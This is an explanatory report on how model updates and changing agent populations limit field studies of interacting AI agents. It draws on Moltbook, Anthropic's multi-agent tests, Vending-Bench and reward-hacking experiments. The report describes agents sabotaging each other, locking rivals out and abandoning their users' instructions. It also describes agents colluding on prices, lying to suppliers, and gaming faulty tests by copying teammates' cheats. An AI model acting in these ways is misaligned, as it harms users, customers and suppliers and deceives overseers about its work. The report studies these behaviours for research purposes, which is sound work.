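# How model updates and changing agent populations limit what field studies of interacting AI agents can show

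## What field studies of interacting agents observe, and how their findings expire

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and memory, and acts towards a goal. In 2026 many agents interact with other agents on social networks, in markets, and in codebases that several of them edit. Researchers have begun to observe agents in these settings, but companies replace the model inside an agent, operators change its settings, platforms rewrite the instructions it follows, and large numbers of agents become inactive within weeks. A finding that was correct for the agents observed can therefore be wrong for the agents in use when someone reads it, a problem that researchers who study human groups mostly avoid.

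### The parts of an agent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a three-step loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome, then starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The planning comes from the model, which is a very large set of numerical weights. A *model snapshot* is one fixed set of weights with a dated name, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which appears on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. An *alias*, such as "latest", is a name that the provider can point at new weights. An agent that calls the alias then runs on a different model, even though its owner has changed nothing.

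The *scaffold* surrounds the model and consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before anything else), the tools, memory handling, the default settings and the control loop. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for added tools and modules, and call the software that runs the loop a harness. The broader sense suits field research better because outside observers can seldom tell whether the harness or the added tools and modules have changed. Some agents also load an *instruction file*, a text file that they fetch and follow. A platform that hosts such a file can change it for all of these agents at once.

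A *field study* observes agents on a live platform or in real use, where the researcher does not control most of what happens. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) contrasts social platforms with benchmarks, where researchers decide which agents take part and what they do. Benchmark builders therefore know the *population mix*, meaning the shares of the different kinds of agent (by model, scaffold and operator) active at a given time. Field researchers have to infer it, mostly from public traces such as posts and votes, which are themselves limited. *When Agents Talk* (2026), an analysis of more than 228,000 posts, documents that agents encounter adversarial instructions in mainstream communities, but it did not examine whether any agent went on to act on them.

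### Moltbook and OpenClaw

Those posts came from Moltbook, the website used in much of the early field research. Researchers probably relied on it partly because they had few alternatives. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose; the agents interact, if at all, through shared documents, calendars and code. Moltbook, by contrast, is a public site where agents do little except address one another.

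Moltbook works like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on them and vote, while people may only watch. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments between the site's launch on 27 January 2026 and 6 October. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site's creator, Matt Schlicht, had an AI assistant write the code, and Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook.

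The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that stays active on the user's own computer and works with models from several developers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its three main parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools, skills are text files that each define a capability, and the heartbeat is a scheduler that wakes the agent at intervals to work through a checklist. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's documentation. Users connect an agent to Moltbook by installing a skill, which instructs the agent to fetch another file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at each check and follow its steps. These are to read the feed and perhaps comment or post. Anyone who edits heartbeat.md therefore changes the instructions for the whole network after about one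 interval. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes in the platform's first 40 days.

Even the number of agents is uncertain. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered accounts, but De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that ever posted or commented. They also cite a security investigation that traced the registrations to about 17,000 people, or about 88 accounts per person. It is also unknown how much of the activity was autonomous. TechRadar relays a CNBC report that people seemed to direct individual posts. De Marzo and colleagues think the volume of activity makes that implausible as a general explanation, though they grant that nobody can fully verify it.

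### Four things that can change

Suppose a study measures the share of Moltbook posts that receive a reply. That outcome, Y, depends on at least four things:

Y = f(model, scaffold, population mix, environment)

If Y describes a single agent, the model and scaffold are that agent's own, and the population mix describes the other agents it interacts with. If Y is an average over the platform, the first two arguments cover all the models and scaffolds present, and the mix gives their weights. The environment is everything else, including the limits the server enforces, the ranking of the feed and the day's news. Since a language model's output varies from run to run, Y is best read as an average over many runs. The formula is useful for keeping track of changes, though not for predicting Y by itself, because each argument changes on its own schedule and mostly through the actions of different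 people.

Developers decide when to release models, but a public release may not reach a given agent. From March to August 2026, Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed one agent that conducts job interviews by video. The vendor launched new models on three dates during that period, but none of the launches changed the agent because the firm running it had fixed the version names. They warn that "[a] fixed name is not a snapshot", since a vendor can alter what it serves under the same name.

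Scaffolds change faster. OpenClaw (2026) published a release on 30 June that fixed problems with message delivery and session continuity, and another thirteen days later that changed how it handles scheduled work and added support for GPT-5.6. A scaffold release can also change which models agents use. In April OpenClaw made DeepSeek V4 Flash the default in its set-up procedure, so people who accepted the default from then on added agents running that model to the population. Instruction files are harder to classify, because their text enters the agent's prompt and so belongs to the scaffold, but the platform controls when it changes.

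No one controls the mix of agents in the population. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active on Moltbook in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped before their 40 days of data ended. They count an agent as stopped if it was silent for the last two days, so the figure could include agents that still post twice a week. But De Marzo and colleagues' longer series leaves little doubt that the number of active agents fell.

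Dates alone are not enough to identify what produced a given behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues call a behaviour instruction-driven if it shifted when the files changed, and model-driven if it persisted through all six changes. The first inference is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because a behaviour that persists through six edits could also come from a part of the scaffold that the edits left alone. For example, they list agents' failure to return to threads they had started as model-driven, but elsewhere they explain it by the fact that, until about 1 March, the checklist had no step telling agents to look for replies.

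### Why interaction makes it harder

Because one agent's behavior can depend on another's, a researcher studying interacting agents has to include the population mix in the formula, which a researcher testing one model alone can leave out.

If a market had ten kinds of agent that did not interact, ten separate tests would describe them all, and the market average would be their results weighted by each kind's share. If the agents deal in pairs, there are 55 possible pairings, counting each kind with itself. An update to one kind alters ten of those pairings, nine of which include a partner that was not updated. For example, a buyer agent with a fixed snapshot and scaffold may stop settling at the first counter-offer and start walking away because the sellers now open with higher prices. Its owner would see the behaviour change but find no cause in the agent itself.

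On Moltbook, such effects spread mainly through the feed. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that the agents keep little memory of what they read there and come to the content fresh at every heartbeat. But they all read from and post to the same feed, so their vocabulary can converge without any of them learning anything. If this is right, a change in what some agents post will alter what the others write for as long as the changed posts remain in the feed.

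The strength of the effect depends on the outcome. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments share very few words with the posts they answer and that only 3.3% of interactions run in both directions, which suggests that the other agent has little influence on a comment's wording. The effect is stronger on whether a post receives any comment at all. After 5 February, when the platform shortened the interval between checks to 30 minutes, posts multiplied faster than comments, and the share of posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Many new agents joined during the same days, so the shorter interval may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a post that would have drawn a comment in January could easily draw none a week later, with no change to the post or its author.

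### Agents that learn and agents that others replace

The older term for shifting counterparts in multi-agent learning is *non-stationarity*, which means that the process producing the data changes over time, so earlier and later observations come from different sources. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) reviews algorithms for settings where several agents adapt at once and each one's best response keeps changing, as when a predator faces prey that can switch strategy. The simplest algorithms in its ranking ignore the switching, the next discard old observations, and the most sophisticated ones model how the opponent reasons about others.

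In that literature, the same players change their strategies over time. The prey adapts to what happens in the game, so its past moves hold some information about its next ones. A model snapshot's weights do not change in use, and anything a deployed agent learns is stored in its context and memory files. When a provider replaces the snapshot, the timing is unrelated to the agents' interactions, so a method that extrapolates from those interactions will not predict the change. Live populations can undergo both kinds of change at once, and an outside observer may be unable to tell a sudden adaptation from a swapped model.

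### Change during a study and change after it

A change during data collection makes it hard to tell what caused the differences a study observes. Anthropic's *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), a digest of updates to the coding agent Claude Code, describes two changes made in a single week. Sonnet 5 became the default model for several types of subscription, and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) began to run in the background by default. A researcher who compared how coding agents shared a repository in June and in July could not tell from the dates alone how much each change contributed to any difference.

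Even a short study can be confounded by changes in the agents while it runs. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports a one-week field experiment on Moltbook and lists one such confound among its limitations. When a session reaches its length limit, OpenClaw automatically condenses the older history, which may alter an agent's behaviour partway through for reasons unrelated to the personality or rules under test. A week was also too short to see reputations form.

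A change to the agents after a study's last observation doesn't undermine the study's reasoning, but it limits what the study can show about later agents. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* cites an Oxford study of health advice whose participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the article discussed it, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The study could be right about what participants got from the older models and still leave readers unsure whether its findings apply to the newer one.

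Zhang and Esposito tried to calculate how long evidence about an agent stays informative. They treated the agent's reliability as a quantity that drifts between evaluations. Let V be the variance of the reliability estimate just after an evaluation, q the variance that unexplained drift adds each week, and D the size of a change that would matter. The estimate's standard deviation then reaches D after (D² − V)/q weeks. With D set to the largest difference they saw across a software deployment, they got about five weeks. That figure is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts in one agent that talks to people, so the method applies more widely than the figure does.

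Some findings outlast the agents that produced them. De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook's launch with the eight months that followed. At launch, a post's upvotes grew more slowly than its number of comments, and this was still true long after most of the early agents had gone. The distribution of comments across posts fitted a simple power law at first, but not over the full period. Temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one time holds at another, can therefore differ between two results from the same platform and team.

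### Release dates and publication dates

One developer's model calendar alone shows the pace of change. Among distributors, GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would withdraw six models from its coding assistant, Copilot, on a single day, with an exception for some subscribers.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 17 February | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
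| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 29 June to 3 July | Anthropic makes Claude Sonnet 5 the default in Claude Code for several subscription types |
| 1 September | Date GitHub set for dropping Opus 4.6 from Copilot, with Opus 5 among the suggested replacements |
| 23 November | Anthropic gives 60 days' notice that Opus 4.5 will retire, and recommends Opus 5.5 |

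Opus 4.6 was thus available in Copilot for less than seven months. Researchers who want to return to a model after it is retired may have no public access to it, and Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limitations on research among the downsides of retiring models.

A new analysis takes weeks to publish at best, and peer review adds months. De Marzo and colleagues dated their manuscript two days after their last observation, which is hardly possible unless the manuscript updates a running analysis. Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data on 9 March and dated their preprint 16 April. That was quick by ordinary standards, but Meta confirmed its purchase of the platform the day after collection ended, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the date of the preprint.

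## How much group behaviour has changed from one model version to the next

A new model release matters to research on groups only if the new model behaves differently around other agents. Field data seldom show whether it does, because so much else changes at the same time. Laboratory tests can isolate the model's effect by keeping the task, the tools and the number of agents fixed and changing only the model version. In these tests, versions released a few months apart have differed greatly on some outcomes, and the newer version has sometimes done worse.

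### Tests that change only the model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares several of the company's Claude models, which come in separate lines (Sonnet, Opus, Mythos and others) with their own version numbers. In one test, the researchers told three agents, all running on the same model in Claude Code, to rewrite a shared piece of server software. They assigned each agent a different new programming language, so the three could not all complete their tasks, and did not mention the other two agents. They let the agents work for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

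An episode ended in a truce if all three agents agreed on a way out of the conflict, by force if one locked the others out (for example, by disabling their accounts), and by passivity if all but one gave up. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, because the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's share runs from about 94% to nearly 100%.

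The models differed mainly in how a conflict ended and were much more alike at the start of an episode. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other's work, and agents on the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. A study that counted acts of sabotage could therefore have found much less change between versions than one that recorded outcomes. A truce was also not always what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and in one of these the losers abandoned their own users' instructions and left the software to the winner.

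The software projects in the same publication make it even harder to call a change between versions an improvement. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Agents proposed changes by opening pull requests, which an agent could then merge into the main code. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both closed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because they didn't work together. The typical agent kept to files that it had written almost entirely by itself, so its changes had little to conflict with. Only the agents on Sonnet 5 both edited each other's files and merged most of their pull requests.

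Opus 4.8 was a clear advance on Opus 4.6 in merged pull requests, but not in how much code the agents shared. The gap in merged pull requests also depended on group size, because the share merged fell steeply for the two older models as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. Anthropic also varied the instructions, prescribing team roles in one version and appointing a chief executive in another, but found that this made little difference, and all the games were bad.

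Group decisions changed more abruptly. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the better option only by pooling them. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Testing agents one at a time would therefore have missed most of the difference between the versions.

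Mythos 5 is almost 50 points above the next-best model on this task, while the other models all lie within 20 points of each other. Anthropic describes performance on the task as rising with a model's intelligence, but a forecast of Mythos 5's result from the earlier versions would probably have been far too low.

The steadiest gains came in a test with only one real agent. The agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Newer models came closer to the best achievable score in all four scenarios. As this rate increased across runs, routing accuracy fell to about 62% with the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% with Mythos 5. Because the scouts followed a script, the test measures how one agent handles unreliable sources, but not how an update to one agent changes what the others do.

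Sometimes a group does better with a new model only because its members are more skilled. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents on Mythos Preview found 266 and agents on Opus 4.8 found 41. But Mythos Preview agents that worked separately used about as much computation per flaw as those with the forum, when the researchers compared only code that both had searched. Coordination may therefore explain little of the gap between the two models.

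Each group in these tests consisted of copies of a single model, and all the models came from one developer. The tests therefore don't show how different kinds of agents deal with each other. Copies also tend to act alike. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude.

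A mixed population can also respond to an update differently from a group of copies. Suppose that half the agents on a platform run a model that always accepts a truce, the other half run one that never does, and the agents meet in random groups of three. If a truce requires all three to accept, only one group in eight will reach one. If the share of accepting agents rises from 50% to 80%, about half the groups will. So a researcher can't calculate the platform's truce rate by averaging the models' individual truce rates, weighted by their shares of the population.

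### Price collusion across successive releases

Sellers of the same goods can raise their profits by agreeing not to undercut each other, and agents on many different models have done so. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic presents this as a general tendency and does not compare model versions. Andon Labs, a company that has agents run simulated and real businesses, has compared versions in a series of tests.

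Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is told in its system prompt that it will be judged solely on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

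| Results published in 2026 | Claude model | Opponents in the Arena | Price collusion by the Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Organised a cartel |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Took part, less often than earlier models |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only model to initiate it, over five games |
| July | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
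| 24 September | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

The cartel in the February round raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By late May, Opus 4.8 was still fixing prices, but less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one case it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to a deal. Andon Labs found no trace of the other misconduct it had seen in the other three models, such as lying about refunds.

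Twelve days later, the direction of change had reversed. In the five Arena games covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, the company ran 24 more simulations of other businesses, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

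Fable 5's rate was more than double Opus 4.8's, but the difference could still be due to chance. If both models had the same underlying rate, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten (two-sided Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.10). The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 10% to 65% for Opus 4.8 and from 43% to 95% for Fable 5. If the true rates were one third and three quarters, a study would need about 23 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to coordinate. Andon Labs doubts that email volume explains the whole difference, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as large for Fable 5.

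Opus 5 colluded in every game it played. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first agreement of that July round, a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale, and cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others accepted. It also reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors over the round. The number of cartels is therefore a poor guide to what customers paid, and two studies of the same games could reach different conclusions if one counted agreements and the other measured prices.

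Collusion then stopped, at least for one round of tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, and that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. Other misconduct continued: Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers. A conclusion drawn by summer that competing agents habitually collude would not have held for the next models tested, and the absence of collusion in those models was not a sign of general honesty.

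The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (six games out of six against none out of four, p ≈ 0.005) is statistically stronger than the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But it is harder to attribute to the model, because all the opponents had changed too. Opus 5 faced a rival that proposed cartels, while Opus 5.5 faced two that did not collude. The thirty rejections suggest that Opus 5.5 would also have behaved well against other opponents, but only games against the old ones could confirm this. GPT-5.5 did behave differently with different opponents, taking part in price cartels in an earlier round against Opus 4.7 but never accepting an offer in the games with Fable 5.

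These swings remain largely unexplained. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, for example against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. That fits one of Andon Labs' findings about the model's weak business results, that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. But lower robustness doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 colluded less or why Fable 5 colluded more. Anthropic adds that its safeguards close the robustness gap in practice, so agents that run with them may differ less than the models do without them. Andon Labs attributes misconduct in general to training environments that reward it, but outsiders can't check this.

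Some of the difference between two versions can come from a setting such as reasoning effort. Opus 4.8 did much better in Vending-Bench 2 when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning fills the context window, so the software has to condense the agent's history more often and the agent forgets more. At "Max", Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, and its history was condensed more than twice as many times. Fable 5 scored about the same at every effort level. The gap between the two models therefore depends on the effort level used in the comparison, and a default that works well for one version may lower the next version's score.

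The agents often knew they were in a simulation, which may have affected how often they colluded. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so because it feared a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. An agent that refuses because it expects a penalty may collude in a market where nobody enforces the rules, so its refusals in the test are weaker evidence of how it would behave in other markets. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers themselves see Vending-Bench more as a source of separate observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

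### Patterns that outlasted the launch of Moltbook

None of these tests ran for months with thousands of agents, so the evidence about which group behaviours last comes from field studies. De Marzo and colleagues have published two versions of their analysis of Moltbook. The February version covers about 46,000 active agents over the platform's first 12 days, and the October version covers eight months. Comparing them is close to replicating the study with mostly different agents.

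One pattern that held is how quickly attention to a post fades. For posts of each age, the researchers measured how much the number of comments had grown in the previous half hour, relative to the comments already there. In February, this relative growth was roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the post's age, so it was about a tenth as fast at ten hours as at one hour. The same decay appears in the October version, in seven monthly cohorts of posts, and earlier research had found it on Twitter. A pattern that people and agents share is unlikely to depend on the details of one model, which may be why it persisted.

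Average upvotes on Moltbook also continued to rise less than proportionally with the number of comments, unlike among humans on Reddit, where the two grow roughly in proportion. Moltbook upvotes grow as the number of comments raised to a power of about 0.78 in the February data and 0.79 over the full period, so a discussion with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes. The launch alone cannot explain the full-period figure, because the first 12 days account for less than a tenth of all the posts collected.

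De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for the missing upvotes. Large discussions might attract more downvotes. Agents might vote for well-known authors and pay little attention to the discussion. Upvotes might stop early while comments keep arriving, which would make the result depend on when the researchers collected the data. Or contentious threads might grow through argument, which draws replies but no approval. None held up. Downvotes, for example, made up only 0.31% of votes, and subtracting them moved the exponent from 0.788 to 0.787. In every subset of the data, the exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873. The pattern is therefore well established, but its cause is unknown, so nobody can say what kind of update would end it.

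In the February data, comments per post followed a power law with an exponent of 1.72 for posts with at least 100 comments, but over eight months a lognormal distribution fits better. Under the power law, about 61% of posts that reach a given number of comments, starting at 100, also reach twice that number. An exponent below 2 also implies that the average number of comments never settles, because ever larger threads keep raising it as the platform grows. The lognormal also allows for some enormous threads, but the proportion of posts that go on to double their comments shrinks as threads get larger, and the average is finite. The February version warned that averages on Moltbook are fundamentally unrepresentative. That may still be good advice, but the mathematical argument for it no longer holds.

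It's not clear that later agents caused this change. The February data contained 10,719 posts with more than 100 comments and the October data 20,564 with at least 100, so about half of the large threads seem to date from the first two weeks. A sample that pools eight months can also depart from a clean power law because it mixes periods with different exponents. Spam also matters most in large threads. The October analysis excludes 33,578 posts that bots had flooded, which make up under 1% of posts but hold about half of all stored comments. The shape of the tail therefore depends partly on the rule for excluding them.

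A platform-wide average can also stay stable while the behaviour of agents on particular models changes a lot. Agents on one new model might upvote more and agents on another less, and the exponent could still stay near 0.79. The safest reading is that the lasting patterns depend on something most of the agents had in common over the eight months, such as the feed they read or habits that many models share. These patterns are weak evidence about the effect of any single update.

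### Differences that come from measurement

Two studies of the same platform can also disagree when the agents have not changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of conversations on Moltbook up to 9 March were flat, meaning that no reply received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues put the share at 13.2% in the October version of their paper, whose data extend to October. A reader comparing the two figures might conclude that agents had learned to hold conversations in the meantime.

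But the 13.2% refers only to discussions with 25 or more comments. A discussion with one comment is flat by definition, and each further comment may answer another comment instead of the post. If each comment after the first has probability p of answering an earlier one, a discussion with n comments is flat with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If p is 8%, 85% of discussions with three comments would be flat, compared with 14% of those with 25. Real discussions are less uniform, but the calculation shows that agents with exactly the same habits could produce both published figures.

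The February version of the paper gives a third value, 69.5%, for discussions with fewer than 100 comments. It lies between the other two and dates from the platform's first 12 days, before either of the other studies had finished collecting data. To find out whether agents became more conversational, a researcher would have to compare discussions of the same size in different months, using the same rule to remove spam.

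## Planning a study whose agents will be updated while it runs

Before collecting data, a researcher has to decide which agents to keep unchanged, how to choose the agents that receive an update, and how to divide the budget between model versions and repeated episodes. These decisions come first because nobody can go back and run an unchanged agent during a month that has passed.

### Keeping some agents unchanged

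A *frozen comparison group* is a set of agents whose model snapshot and scaffold the researcher keeps fixed while other agents change. If the reply rate falls by ten percentage points for both frozen and updated agents in the week of an update, the cause was probably something that affected both groups, such as a new feed ranking or a busy news week. The comparison also guards against changes in the measurement, such as an update to the model the researcher uses to classify posts.

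To freeze the model, a researcher can call a dated snapshot or run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Snapshots give access to the strongest models, but the provider can withdraw them. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Opus 4.5, and with that much notice a six-month study could lose its comparison group well before the end. Nobody else can alter downloaded weights, but a model small enough for a research budget may not manage the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads among coding agents. The commercial models worked in a loop with five tools. Two open models, with about eight billion parameters each, were not working as agents, because they only gave single replies to a prompt that contained the task files.

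The scaffold needs the same care, down to single sentences. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. A platform could change its agents' behavior more by adding a line like this to an instruction file than many model updates would.

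Memory is harder to freeze because an agent's notes from last week enter its prompt this week. Researchers can start new frozen agents partway through the study and compare them with the old ones. If the two sets behave differently, the cause is probably the old agents' accumulated memory or their accounts' reputation.

### Four combinations of agent and counterparts

An agent that is never updated still responds to the agents it deals with. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with the same rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Theft, violence or arson made up 4.6% of the actions of Grok 4.1 Fast agents in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. For Gemini 3 Flash agents, the rates were 5.3% and 4.2%.

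The sizes of these differences are uncertain. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town, and the Grok town lost all its agents within four days, so its rate covers only the first few days. In the mixed town, the three agents running Gemini had rates from 0.6% to 7.8%, although they shared a model.

A two-by-two design separates the effect of an update from the effect of changing counterparts. The researcher observes both fixed and updated agents, each with fixed counterparts and with changing ones. The percentages below are invented examples of the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

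| | Fixed counterparts | Changing counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | A = 60% | B = 45% |
| Updated agent | C = 50% | D = 55% |

| Contrast | Question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| C − A | What does the update do when the agent keeps its old counterparts? | −10 |
| B − A | What happens to an unchanged agent when its counterparts change? | −15 |
| D − B | What does the update do once the counterparts have changed? | +10 |
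| D − A | How much has the agent's behaviour changed in total? | −5 |

In this example, the update reduces the number of deals agents close with the old counterparts and increases the number they close with the new ones. An owner deciding whether to update today needs D − B. Someone who watches the platform without a comparison group sees only D − A, and might conclude that the update made agents slightly worse at closing deals. Andon Labs' comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 also measured a D − A difference, because every opponent had changed along with the Claude model.

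A frozen group on a live platform supplies only B. To obtain A and C, the researcher must also run the counterparts, usually in a private copy of the market or repository. But if A and C come from the copy and B and D come from the live platform, the columns also differ in their environment. Running all four combinations in the copy, with newer counterparts in the second column, avoids this difference. The researcher can then measure D − B on the live platform as well. If the two values of D − B are close, the copy is a reasonable substitute for the platform, at least for that contrast.

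The term "fixed counterparts" is also ambiguous. It can mean unchanged agents that respond to what the studied agent does, or recorded messages that are replayed whatever it does. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse a ranking. In its example, people ask a model for help with an email and give it a harder task if the first draft is excellent. The new model is as good as the old one on routine emails and better on difficult ones (70% usable drafts against 30%). Yet it scores 81% over two rounds against the old model's 87%, because its excellent first drafts lead people to give it more of the difficult requests. On a fixed set of requests, the new model would have scored higher. Li writes about human users, but an agent that negotiates well could face harder bargaining from other agents in the same way.

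Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments mostly belong in the top row of the two-by-two table, because they hold the agent fixed and vary what its teammates have done. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. He instructed the agent not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first 14 experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with the snapshot and settings fixed.

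When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In live teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison could mislead, because agents who saw a cheat may have been working on problems that encourage cheating. So in later experiments Vaid planted the same cheat in every record and changed only the label. When the cheat was labeled as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding only a one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered this to 68%.

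The experiments can't show what a model update does, although the last three repeat key conditions on five other models. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 96% cheated on GPT-5.6 Luna, 86% on the much older GPT-4.1 and 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra, so the two GPT-5.6 variants differed more from each other than either did from GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts, but it was the only Anthropic model tested. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The difference between the two studies' results could come from the model versions or from the setting. The experiments also can't show how a mixed group adapts when some of its members change, because the planted teammates could not react to the agent under test and the agents in the large live networks all ran on a single model.

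Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis code before each experiment and dated any later amendment. A field study also needs a rule, set in advance, for handling the data if a provider updates a model partway through. Otherwise the researcher can decide after seeing the results whether to treat the update as a nuisance or as the finding.

### Updating whole communities

Picking agents at random from one platform is the simplest way to choose which ones get an update. But the updated agents then interact with the others, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what would happen if all the agents were updated.

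Competition tends to exaggerate the effect. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) measured this on Airbnb by comparing a higher guest fee with a lower one. If one listing's fee rises, some guests book a cheaper listing nearby, so the lower-fee group gains bookings that the higher-fee group loses. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters, then assigned fees listing by listing in a quarter of the clusters and cluster by cluster in the rest. They estimate that this interference accounted for 32.6% of the effect found with listing-by-listing assignment. In a second test, of an algorithm that suggests prices to hosts, the estimate was 54%, but they could not distinguish it from zero.

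Imitation biases the comparison in the opposite direction. If an update makes agents cheat unprompted and only half of a team receives it, the other half may copy the cheats. The two halves would then look alike, and the update would seem harmless. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so the bias could be large.

Randomising whole communities avoids most of this. All the agents in one repository or one private marketplace receive the update together, and other repositories or marketplaces serve as the comparison. According to *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014), this helps most when interactions are strong and mostly within tight groups. Moltbook's submolts would make poor units because agents in different submolts read the same feed. Outside researchers usually cannot assign updates on someone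 else's platform, so they have to run the communities themselves or work with the operator.

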